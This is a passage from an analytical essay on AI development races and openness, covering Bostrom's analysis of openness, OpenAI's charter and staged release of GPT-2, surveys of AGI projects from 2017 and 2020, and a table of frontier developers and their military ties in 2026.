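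He was less confident about the alternative. People in the field had told him that competition was already intensifying, and he wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate attempt by careful people to get ahead of careless ones.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted much of this argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware (quoted in Willison 2024). He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. To him, "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and OpenAI didn't have to share the science. In the short term, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment.

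Some critics objected to OpenAI's existence as well as its openness. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that by becoming a credible close competitor to DeepMind, OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been without a race. Sharing its results also made it easier for other competitors to appear, some of which might care less about safety than either company did. A careful new developer still adds competitive pressure, so it reduces the risk only if its influence on the others outweighs that pressure.

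### Bostrom on openness and the race

The most thorough analysis was *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016), which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017. Nick Bostrom also co-wrote the 2013 race model with two others. He generally used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas, but he also considered openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A developer can be very open about one of these and secretive about another. He examined three effects of openness: it may speed up AI development, make the race between developers closer, and let more people engage with the technology.

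Openness spreads techniques and saves researchers from duplicating work, but it can discourage companies from investing in ideas that rivals can copy for free. Bostrom thought that a single developer who chose to be more open would probably speed up progress. If a law or social norm pushed every developer towards openness, he couldn't tell which effect would be stronger. Companies would still have some selfish reasons to publish. Sutskever mentioned that talented young researchers want to build a reputation, so they prefer employers who let them present their work.

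Faster progress would leave less time to improve institutions and methods of coordination, and to solve the control problem, which is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. Safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so more openness would mainly speed up other AI research. But Bostrom expected the effect on speed to be modest. He thought speed mattered most to people who prioritize those alive today, because almost 1% of the population dies each year and would miss the benefits if AI came later.

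He was more concerned that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in their computing power and data. More of them will be near the frontier, and the leader will have less room to be careful.

In Bostrom's main example, researchers can finish the controls only once the rest of the AI is fully functional, and designing, building and testing them takes another six months. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead must either skip it or let a rival overtake it, and the rival may be less careful. If the developer pauses, it may also lose its influence over what happens next.

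Additional competitors make this worse. A joint pause becomes harder to agree on, and it becomes more likely that at least one competitor will go ahead without safeguards. If each competitor independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

A close race also prevents a leader from accepting a safer but less effective system. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or one whose developers have to restrict its abilities. A six-month lead might be enough for a pause, but a system like this is at a disadvantage for as long as it competes, so the leader needs a large advantage in technology or computing power to compensate. It could then use the safer system until researchers found a safe method without the handicap, and meanwhile negotiate an agreement that stopped others from launching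 the unsafe version.

### Monopoly and the number of parties

Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. He was less sure that a world with many centres of power would be safe. Technology might at some point make attack much easier than defence. For example, it might be cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism but prohibitively expensive to protect against it. Safety would then depend on the restraint of every person or group with access to the technology. To avoid this, the world might need an arrangement that can settle its most serious coordination problems, and Bostrom thought this would be easier to establish if fewer parties had advanced AI at first.

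He used the term "singleton" for a world with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a system in which many people have a say. Someone can therefore oppose control by a small group and still worry that openness would make global coordination harder.

Bostrom used a simple model to show that openness can also increase the chance that a small group takes control. In the model, AI requires several key ideas, and in closed development each group has to discover all of them itself. If one researcher has a chance *p* of finding a particular idea in a given period, a group of *n* researchers has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding all *k* ideas is then *p*ᵏ for the single researcher and (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)ᵏ for the group.

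Suppose that AI requires three ideas and that each researcher has a 10% chance of finding any one of them. A group of ten then has a 65% chance of finding each idea and about a 28% chance of finding all three. A lone researcher has a 0.1% chance of finding all three, so the group is about 276 times as likely to succeed. If others have already published two of the ideas, the group's chance is 65% and the lone researcher's is 10%, a ratio of only 6.5. A small team therefore gains most from openness when only one insight is missing and the hardware is readily available.

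### Help and supervision from outside

Openness also lets outsiders improve both the safety and the capabilities of a system. Bostrom gave two reasons to expect safety to gain more. First, developers get frequent, objective feedback on how well their system performs but much less on whether it is safe, so they can deceive themselves more easily about safety. Independent researchers can correct them. Second, safety benefits everyone, so outsiders with no stake in a company's success may be more willing to work on it than the company's own staff.

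An unusually conscientious developer might have reason to be secretive, because less conscientious outsiders could shift its work away from safety. But Bostrom warned that most developers will consider themselves unusually conscientious, whether or not they are, so any of them could use this argument as an excuse for secrecy.

Outsiders can supervise a project's plans and goals without seeing its code. If developers are open about what their systems can do and what they expect next, governments and the public can prepare, and governments can more easily see when to take control of a project. But publishing the code would spread the technology to many places, including other countries, so a government could no longer take control of it by taking over one company.

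A habit of sharing might also make developers less hostile to one another. If they expect to share in the benefits even when a rival wins, they have less reason to put speed before safety. In the terms of the race models, openness reduces both enmity and leads. In the 2013 model, less enmity lowers the risk, but smaller leads raise it.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Because these effects differ, Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately.

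| What a developer is open about | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Useful technology spreads faster and monopoly is less likely | The leader has less room to pause or to accept a slower system | Good in the near term, doubtful when advanced AI is close |
| Safety methods and risks | Outside researchers can contribute | The details may reveal how to build a more capable system | Good if developers can avoid revealing too much else |
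| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals trust each other more, and projects with widely shared goals attract support | Little that he identified | Generally good |

He called openness about safety methods "unambiguously good" provided that it did not lead to too much openness of other kinds. That was too strong, because in a later model by Stafford and colleagues, a small safety advance can tempt rivals to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. His case for openness about goals has held up better, because it does not depend on how rivals use a technique. He also recommended that developers own shares in one another, set up joint research ventures and pledge to collaborate, possibly with a neutral third party to monitor their progress and settle disputes.

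Bostrom's doubts about sharing code may apply less to early work. Anything a developer publishes long before AGI would probably have spread widely by the final stage of the race even if the developer had tried to keep it secret, so early secrecy may do little to preserve a lead. A developer could therefore start out open and become closed later, much as Sutskever intended. But Bostrom noticed that this would defeat one of the main purposes of openness, because a developer's early openness is not a credible promise to share AGI if it can stop sharing when its research becomes most valuable.

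After Bostrom's technical report came out, Krakovna argued that complete openness and complete secrecy would both be very bad. She thought withholding all code was impractical because researchers want recognition and need to reproduce each other's results. As a compromise, she suggested publishing only the code for the objective. This would suit a system whose goals are written into its program, but it would reveal less about a deep-learning system, which may learn to pursue something other than its stated objective.

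### Does equal code leave computing power as the main difference?

Bostrom's fear of a closer race depends on the claim that developers with the same code will have similar capabilities unless they differ in computing power and data. Lawrence raised the problem of data at the start of the dispute, arguing in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* that open algorithms were only a first step.

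OpenAI's own work soon illustrated how much depended on resources. In 2019 it described its language model GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Anyone who knew how the earlier model worked had the basic method, but they needed the data and computing power to repeat it at that size. Copying a method also takes skill. Bostrom himself acknowledged that copying an idea takes time and effort, so whoever has it first keeps an advantage for a while even after publishing it.

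Open code is therefore likely to narrow leads without removing them, and it brings well-funded rivals closest to the leader. Alexander's worry about the most careless person in the world is too broad, because a careless person without enough hardware cannot simply run Dr. Good's design. Hibbard made a related point in his reply to Alexander on takeoff speed, noting how much computing the first human-level AI would require. Sutskever's worry about an unscrupulous developer with an overwhelming amount of hardware is more realistic. The open-weight models released since 2023 lower this hardware barrier, because users do not have to pay for the training.

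If developers differ mainly in computing power, coordination may become easier in one respect. Bostrom pointed out that governments can control computing power to some extent, whereas an algorithmic breakthrough might happen unexpectedly in a single laboratory. He also noted that computing power is spread across many countries and available to anyone with enough money, so control by one government would not be enough.

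### Would many AIs check one another?

Altman's answer about Dr. Evil assumed that AIs in the hands of good people would restrain the bad ones. Bostrom found this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness. He argued that having many AIs does not guarantee that they will act in human interests or stay under human control. He compared this to the position of the other hominid species that once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*. Having many humans competing with each other did little to help those species.

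Open code may also make the AIs too similar to check one another. If several developers build on the same published design, their systems may all share a flaw and fail in the same way. Developers who worked in secret would be more likely to invent different designs, but fewer of them might succeed, so Bostrom could not say whether openness would make the AIs more diverse. Even different systems can interact in harmful ways, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 "flash crash" in American financial markets.

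Bostrom did say the argument could work if the AIs had different goals and none was strong enough to seize control, alone or with allies. They might then compete to serve people, much as companies compete for customers. But companies operate under a state that enforces the law, and it is unclear how long a balance between AIs would last without one. He also made a less attractive comparison, to seventeenth-century Europe, in which the AIs would be strong states and human populations would be small principalities seeking protection from whichever side was winning.

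The argument is more convincing for misuse of limited systems, where people stay in control and can defend themselves with similar tools. For example, an AI that finds weaknesses in software can help to repair them as well as exploit them. The argument is much less convincing for biological attacks, because a defensive AI does not by itself produce or distribute vaccines. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still wants to put AI in the hands of as many people as possible, but acknowledges that society will need defences that work against any pathogen if AI makes new ones easier to create.

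### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI revised its position in a charter published in April 2018. It said it was still publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This was close to the division Bostrom had recommended. Musk had recently distanced himself from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).

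The charter also promised that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It made this promise because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for proper precautions.

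In the race model, if OpenAI were a close second, its promise would let the leader complete Bostrom's six months of control work with OpenAI's help and without fear that OpenAI would overtake it. Other rivals could still overtake the leader unless they were further behind or had made the same promise.

The wording also let OpenAI decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and had a better-than-even chance of success. Researchers disagree widely about how close AGI is, so a developer that did not want to stop could easily conclude that no rival was close enough yet. In the charter, OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believed policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. That commitment gave it a reason to keep competing until the promise took effect.

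OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. But the principles that Altman published in April 2026 do not repeat the promise (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Instead, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. This would involve more parties than the 2018 clause, and OpenAI might have to delay its own work, but Altman does not state what would trigger such cooperation or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

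### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first applied its more cautious publishing policy to GPT-2, announced in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could often write several coherent paragraphs on a familiar subject, but it sometimes made mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the full model, the dataset or the training code.

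OpenAI withheld the model because it feared misuse, not because of the race to AGI. It worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first. It also hoped to give the field time to discuss when researchers should hold back their work, a question that biologists and computer security experts had long debated. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure that it was right.

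Reactions to OpenAI's decision not to release the full GPT-2 model were mixed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers were largely critical, and that some claimed the model was nothing special and OpenAI was seeking publicity. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been easier to generate and people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

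In May 2019 OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger versions with selected partners studying the risks. It also published a large set of the models' outputs to help researchers learn to detect machine-written text. OpenAI planned to release larger versions gradually and assess the effects after each stage. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported the next stage in August, which came with a paper on the effects so far. OpenAI published the full model that November.

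Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but he credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each level of capability. His view of GPT-2 is reasonable in hindsight, but GPT-2 was a fairly weak model, and its release does not show that a more capable one would be equally harmless. The staged release also did not test Bostrom's concern about leads, since OpenAI was not trying to gain time for control work.

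The episode showed how far a developer's caution depends on its rivals. OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version in May partly because it believed that many others could already train a similar model. Releasing in stages let OpenAI stop before publishing a more capable model, but it could not take back what it had already released. It also could not keep a capability out of circulation once others who were able to reproduce it decided to release it.

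## The surveys of AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

Neither the race models nor the dispute over openness showed how many organisations were trying to build AGI or where they worked. Earlier surveys of the field had compared technical designs, usually from selected examples. When Baum announced the 2017 survey in his institute's newsletter, he wrote that research on AGI risk had been largely disconnected from the actual state of AGI development. He set out to list every active project and record the facts relevant to ethics, risk and policy. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider search.

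### How the authors found and classified projects

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum compiled the first survey from 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, keyword searches and what he already knew. In 2020 the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They used only public information and searched mainly in English.

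A project counted as active if it had shown activity in the previous three years, so it could stay on the list after it closed. The 2020 list includes Uber AI Labs, for example, although Uber shut it down that year. A project did not have to show technical progress, because it might have been doing its research in private.

The authors then recorded seven attributes of each project: the type of institution, whether it published code, any military connections, nationality, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. Several definitions are broad, which affects what one can conclude from the totals.

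The surveys classified a project as "open-source" if it had some AGI-related code online, and as having a military connection if it received any military funding, including for basic research. A project's lead country was the one where its leadership worked, and its partner countries could include any country where it had a satellite office. The surveys recorded only explicitly stated goals, so a company that never mentioned profit was not recorded as seeking it. Size was based mainly on the number of full-time staff, from about five or fewer for a small project to about 50 or more for a large one.

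Fitzgerald and colleagues describe their method as interpretive and expect other researchers to classify some projects differently. Safety was particularly hard to judge. They recorded Susaro, a small American company, as active on safety because it promised to build safety into its systems. Yet its leader had dismissed a class of AGI doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent. They gave the same rating to Cyc, a commercial reasoning system begun in 1984, because a partner company said that experts could review the software's reasoning.

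### How much changed between the surveys

Baum found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 37 countries in 2020. Little of this increase was real growth. When Fitzgerald and colleagues used what they had learned in 2020 to recount the 2017 projects, they found that at least 70 had been active then, in 36 countries.

| | 2017, first search | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
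|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Countries leading a project | 14 | 20 | 23 |
| Projects in private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Projects in academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Some AGI code online | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| AGI code on request only | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Stated goal of benefiting humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
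| Stated goal of advancing knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Small projects | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Large projects | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three columns use the 2020 definitions. Some projects belong to two types of institution or state more than one goal. Differences between the first and third columns reflect both real changes and a better search, so it is fairer to compare the second and third.

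Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 survey, 26 came from new search methods, mostly Crunchbase and GitHub. The old methods alone would have added only 13 projects to the 33 remaining from the first survey, for a total of 46, almost exactly the original number.

The share of projects with open code was 46% in 2020, the same as the recounted share for 2017. The first search had put the 2017 share at 56%, so without the recount, developers would seem to have become more secretive. Baum's search had missed many small companies, which were less likely to publish code. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that recent discussions about when AI researchers should publish had not yet had a significant effect on AGI projects.

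Some changes between 2017 and 2020 were real, with 13 projects becoming inactive and 15 new ones starting. Private corporations gained seven projects, and academic institutions lost six, mainly because project leaders moved to other work or retired. The recount may also understate growth. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, so they could be counted only in hindsight, which was not yet possible for 2020. The 2020 survey gives a rough guess that about six more projects were active that year but not yet visible.

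### Who was large, and who was left out

Not all of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey were serious contenders. In the 2013 race model, every team draws its capability from the same range, but 53 of the surveyed projects were in the two smallest size classes, which cover up to about 15 full-time staff. The smallest appeared to be one person's hobby, and the largest had over 100 times as many staff. Each project counts once in the totals, whether it is DeepMind or NDEYSS, a GitHub project whose creator hoped to copy human minds into machines, so percentages based on those totals mostly describe small projects.

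Better searching added 39 projects, but only two were medium-sized and none was larger. The 2017 survey may therefore have included all the larger projects, at least among those that were public and fitted its definition of AGI.

Only four projects were large in 2020: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic projects in Lausanne, Switzerland, both started by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Blue Brain was building detailed simulations of the mouse brain. The Human Brain Project, which combined brain research with simulation and computing, had $1 billion in European Commission support over ten years. Both had many staff but were not necessarily close to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a rough proxy for capability and warned that it could mislead. They also excluded similar American and Japanese brain programmes as basic neuroscience,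 so they were inconsistent about which projects to include.

The survey excluded deep learning groups that did not explicitly aim at AGI. It included DeepMind and OpenAI but left out Google Brain, which it classed as mainly a narrow AI group, although Google Brain researchers had worked on AGI with DeepMind. The survey also checked seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found no AGI projects at any of them.

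A group's description of its own aims could decide whether it counted as an AGI project. Tencent AI Lab, part of a Chinese technology company, did not list AGI among its research areas, but it was included after Tencent reported that its game-playing system would help it advance towards AGI. However, another 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI were excluded and listed separately because they showed little sign of doing so.

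Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the landscape would look substantially different if deep learning could lead to AGI. Today's frontier developers rely on deep learning, so this is the surveys' most serious limitation. Both surveys describe the people who openly pursued AGI, but provide much less information about the full range of organisations that had the means to pursue it.

### Did allied countries really lead?

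Fitzgerald and colleagues' first argument for cooperation is about geography. If most projects, including the larger ones, are in the United States and allied countries, their leaders can coordinate informally more easily, and public rules agreed among these countries would cover most AGI development. They thought this could make a dangerous race avoidable.

In 2020, 32 of the 72 projects were led from the United States, five from China and four from the United Kingdom. Thirteen of the American projects were in California. The American universities were scattered across the country, but the companies were mostly in a few metropolitan areas. DeepMind, in London, was the largest company outside these areas.

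The claim about allies is imprecise. The abstract of the 2017 survey, published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, places all of the larger projects in the United States or an ally, but the Human Brain Project was based in neutral Switzerland, with partners in several allied countries. The institute's summary goes further, stating that only Chinese and Russian projects were entirely outside the United States and its allies. Yet the 2017 data list no partner countries for NNAISENSE, a Swiss company, or Alice in Wonderland, a university project in Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO. The summary is correct only if "ally" included friendly countries without a defence treaty.

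A stricter count of the 2020 list includes only projects led from the United States or from countries that had mutual defence treaties with it. Seventeen projects were led from such treaty countries: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Iceland, the Czech Republic and Turkey. Together with the American projects, they make 49 of 72, or 68%. Brazil's one project would bring the total to 50 if the Rio Treaty, an inter-American defence pact, counts as an alliance. A looser count, without Brazil but with the seven projects led from Switzerland, Austria, Finland, Ireland and Sweden, gives 56, or 78%.

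The result for the four large projects depends much more on the definition. One was American, one was British and two were Swiss, both based in Lausanne. If the Lausanne projects were unlikely to build AGI first, the two most important were still in the United States and Britain, its ally. That supports the authors' conclusion better than the total number of projects does, since an agreement between DeepMind and OpenAI would have mattered more than one among dozens of hobbyists. But the conclusion is then fragile, because it depends on just two companies.

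Geographic concentration makes AGI projects easier to regulate only while projects elsewhere are far behind. In 2020, no Chinese or Russian project was larger than medium-sized, but the institute had warned in 2017 that some Chinese projects belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly. Fitzgerald and colleagues cited a proposal for an international treaty to stop dangerous work moving to unregulated countries. Such moves would still be a concern even if every existing project were in an allied country.

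The authors also considered what the geographic concentration of projects meant for people in other regions. They saw a case for more AGI research there, or for giving those regions more say in how AGI is governed. Alternatively, policymakers could focus on the regions that already had projects. This would make agreement easier, but it would exclude most of the people whom AGI might affect.

### China's nine projects

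China led five projects in 2020 and was a partner in four others. The United States took part in six of these nine. Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that the relationship between the two countries was more cooperative than competitive.

The 2020 survey contains an error about how China's role had changed, describing four partnerships in 2020 as "a decrease from 3 in 2017". Either the direction or one of the numbers is wrong, so this sentence is not evidence of a trend. The project entries do confirm the four partnerships for 2020, and therefore the total of nine.

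The six shared projects are weaker evidence of cooperation than the number suggests:

| Project | Led from | What linked it to the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Research | China | Its own office in California |
| Tencent AI Lab | China | Its own office in Seattle |
| AIBrain | United States | Its own expansion to Shenzhen |
| Graphen | United States | A location in China |
| OpenCog | United States | Activity in China as well as Ethiopia |
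| SingularityNET | Netherlands | Partner locations in both countries |

An office in California lets Baidu hire American researchers, but it does not require Baidu to agree on anything with an American developer. None of these entries describes a joint safety project between Chinese and American developers. They do show that people and companies could move between China and the United States, which makes contact easier, and that companies were competing for staff in each other's countries.

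The United States had no part in the remaining three projects. One was He4o, a small GitHub project. The other two, the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a government institution. Both had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and they were the only projects in the survey based solely in a government. So the American links were with Chinese companies but not with the projects closest to the Chinese state, where diplomatic contact might have been most useful.

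The surveys may also have missed Chinese work because their searches were in English. Hannas and Chang report in the defence journal *PRISM* that Chinese papers on brain-inspired AI began to increase in 2016. In August 2017 China's main funder of individual scholars' research invited proposals for 25 AI projects, most of them related to the brain. Many of these grants may have supported work too narrow to count as an AGI project, but they suggest that a search in Chinese would have found more candidates.

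### Governments and militaries

Nine projects had identifiable military connections in 2020, compared with ten in 2017. Three of the ten had become inactive, including one at Singapore's main defence research agency, while the two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had gained military connections. Most of the connections were grants for basic research from American agencies such as the Office of Naval Research. The main exceptions were Cyc, whose company had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military, and Soar, a university project that gave rise to a company advertising military applications.

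The authors found no large government AGI project and inferred that no government was then aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Governments might therefore act mainly as regulators of private developers. This would make cooperation easier, because a state that is not racing to build AGI has less to give up in a joint agreement.

However, public sources are poor evidence for this. Fitzgerald and colleagues recognised that a state seeking a strategic lead would have good reason to hide its programme. They could not determine whether 61 of the 72 projects had military connections. Their results are evidence against a large, public, state-funded effort like the race to the Moon, but they reveal little about secret programmes.

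### Were the projects one community?

Fitzgerald and colleagues saw the links between projects as a sign of a community working at least partly towards common goals, unlike the competing teams in the race models. They gave ten examples of such links, which vary greatly in strength.

Three of the examples are pairs of projects with a common leader, founder or parent: Goertzel's OpenCog and SingularityNET, Markram's two in Lausanne, and the two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A fourth pair came from the same group at Temple University in Philadelphia. The projects in each pair are unlikely to race each other, largely because they are almost the same organisation, so their connection does not show that independent developers would cooperate.

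In other, past examples, the leader of Sigma, a project modelling human-like intelligence, had helped lead Soar, and two other academic projects had briefly combined their models. Marcus Hutter, who led the theoretical project AIXI in Australia, was on leave at DeepMind. Such a move carries knowledge and personal trust between projects, but it may also strengthen one by weakening the other. Hutter may have paused AIXI while he was away.

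The strongest example of cooperation is the safety research that DeepMind and OpenAI did together, because they were the two largest companies in the survey and had different owners. The 2020 survey says that the two continued to collaborate, but its evidence is from 2017, when they published joint work on training AI from human preferences. That work shows that rivals could share safety research, but not that they were still doing so in 2020.

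The collaboration also did not end the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, explicitly to develop AGI, while DeepMind's owner, Google, was one of Microsoft's main competitors. Two companies can work together on AI safety while each still wants to build AGI first. The joint research did not require either company to slow down, which is the part of cooperation that puts a developer at a disadvantage in most race models.

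The improved search also made the network look looser, since the newly found projects had fewer connections than those in the first survey. Many of these additions were small private companies. Baum's original sample relied heavily on the field's own journal and conferences, where people who knew one another were more likely to appear, so the field may never have been as close-knit as the 2017 survey suggested.

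### Goals and attention to safety

Thirty-eight projects said they wanted to benefit humanity. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this modest consensus could make projects less eager to compete, which in the 2013 race model would mean lower enmity and less risk.

The statements behind this figure were often very general. Facebook's CommAI was counted because it aimed to build software agents that would be useful in people's daily lives, and Graphen, an American company, because it hoped to "make an impact in real life". Only three projects said they aimed to make a profit, although 45 were in for-profit corporations. The survey acknowledged that the true number seeking profit was probably higher, and that some developers might present themselves as responsible while pursuing their own interests.

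Even sincere statements of humanitarian goals may not reduce rivalry, because enmity depends on how a developer expects a particular rival to use AGI. Two developers can both want to help humanity without trusting each other to do it. DeepMind and OpenAI both stated humanitarian goals, yet OpenAI's founders had started their company partly because they feared that Google, which owned DeepMind, would control advanced AI. The authors also mention that one project might understand human benefit as prosperity and another as freedom or happiness.

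Projects also have to care about safety before they can cooperate on it. In 2020, 18 projects had dedicated safety efforts and another 12 acknowledged the problem. Four dismissed it, including a Turkish project whose leader called the fear of AGI "comical". Fitzgerald and colleagues could not identify a position for the remaining 38. Some may have worked on safety privately, but they considered widespread neglect more likely.

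Attention to safety varied by type of institution. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 worked on safety or acknowledged it, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic projects. Many academic projects treated AGI as an intellectual problem. The survey therefore suggested different remedies, such as research review boards in universities and financial incentives for companies. A review board would have no authority over a private company unless the company or a government gave it some.

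DeepMind and OpenAI were active on safety, while the authors found no stated position on it for either of the Lausanne projects. So the companies with the best chance of influencing a race were more interested in safety than the average project. Their interest was a better basis for cooperation than the general consensus on goals, but cooperation still depended on what each company would give up when safety and speed conflicted.

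### What open code changed

Open code was the main complication in the authors' optimistic account. Thirty-three projects had some AGI code online, and another five supplied it on request. Since this code could reach any country, a policy that covered every known project might still miss people who had downloaded it. The list of countries could also be incomplete, because the authors did not try to trace countries involved only through open code.

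The surveys show that people could obtain code, but not how much they could do with it. The 2020 survey counted OpenAI as open-source even though it had withheld the full GPT-2 model for much of 2019. Projects could also become more restrictive. Cyc offered open-source code from 2001 to 2017 but then required a licence. Bostrom had already pointed out that developers with the same code could still differ in computing power and data, and the surveys did not compare projects on either.

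The small projects that the surveys found on GitHub are some evidence that individuals in many places could take up AGI work. Binary Neurons Network was in Russia and He4o was in China, and both published their own code. However, this doesn't show that they built on anyone else's work, and both projects were still small. The clearest danger in 2020 was that open code might help a much better-resourced organisation, and neither survey could detect that if the organisation did not describe its work as AGI research.

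Openness also helped create some of the ties that the authors welcomed. Facebook published its CommAI environment, which GoodAI, a company in Prague, used in a competition it sponsored. Eleven of the 15 academic projects published code, compared with 14 of the 39 in private corporations. Fitzgerald and colleagues associated the academic projects' openness with a more collaborative culture, and thought the secrecy of the newly identified companies might indicate a more competitive field.

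The developers disagreed about whether openness was safe. SingularityNET and MARAGI, an open-source project run by one programmer, wanted to make AGI research available to everyone. The Human Brain Project worried that militaries could use open code for harmful purposes. Big Mother, a British non-profit, restricted its code to members, hoping to build a collaborative community. This keeps some of the benefits of sharing and lets the project choose who takes part, but it loses that control once a member passes the code on.

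## Where frontier AI is developed now and what links the developers

Of the four large projects in the 2020 survey, only DeepMind and OpenAI later built frontier models. The other two, both brain projects in Lausanne, have since ended. The systems that now lead the field came from deep learning, most of which the survey left out. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Its abilities came largely from its size, and this encouraged other companies to spend far more on computing power. In 2023 Google merged its Brain group with DeepMind.

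Universities and small groups could not keep up. The Next Web (2026) reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, $218 billion of it in California, and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out government money, which matters more in China, so they probably exaggerate the difference in total spending.

Chinese companies came close to the frontier anyway. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no AGI project at Alibaba in 2020. In 2025, Alibaba released 11 notable models, behind only OpenAI (19) and Google (12). These counts come from Stanford University's annual AI Index, as summarised in Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*. Two other leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were founded in 2023.

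### The main developers

The table covers eleven developers at or near the frontier in late 2026.

| Developer | Country | Owner or main investors | Release practice | Military ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank | Leading models closed, some open weights | US Defense Department contract (2025) |
| Anthropic | United States | Amazon and Google among the largest investors | Closed | US Defense Department contract (2025), then a dispute over limits on military use |
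| Google | United States, with DeepMind in London | Alphabet, a listed company | Gemini closed, Gemma open weights | US Defense Department contract (2025) |
| Meta | United States | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg controls most votes | Once mainly open weights, now mixed | Opened its Llama models to US defence agencies (2024) |
| xAI | United States | SpaceX | Leading models closed, some older ones open weights | US Defense Department contract (2025) |
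| Mistral | France | ASML, Nvidia, venture funds | Many open weights, some closed | Agreement with the French armed forces ministry |
| DeepSeek | China | Liang Wenfeng and his hedge fund, High-Flyer | Open weights | US officials allege that it helps China's military |
| Alibaba | China | Listed | Many open weights, some leading models closed | US officials allege that it helps China's military, which it denies |
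| Moonshot | China | Alibaba, Tencent, venture funds | Open weights | None well documented |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | Listed; early investors include Alibaba, Tencent and state funds | Mostly open weights | US trade blacklist over alleged military help (2025), which it denies |
| Xiaomi | China | Listed; Lei Jun controls most votes | Open weights | The US called it a military company in 2021, then withdrew the label after a lawsuit |

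None of the eleven is a government project, and neither were the leading projects in 2020. But all five American companies have offered their models to the US military, whereas only nine of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey had known military connections. Evidence of Chinese companies' military ties is harder to judge, because much of it consists of accusations by a rival government. Fitzgerald and colleagues had hoped that governments would act mainly as regulators. A government that depends on a developer for defence has a reason to protect that developer's lead, and may be less willing to agree to limits on it.

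### Three measures of concentration

How concentrated frontier AI is in the United States and its allies depends on whether one measures it by number of models, computing power or top rankings.

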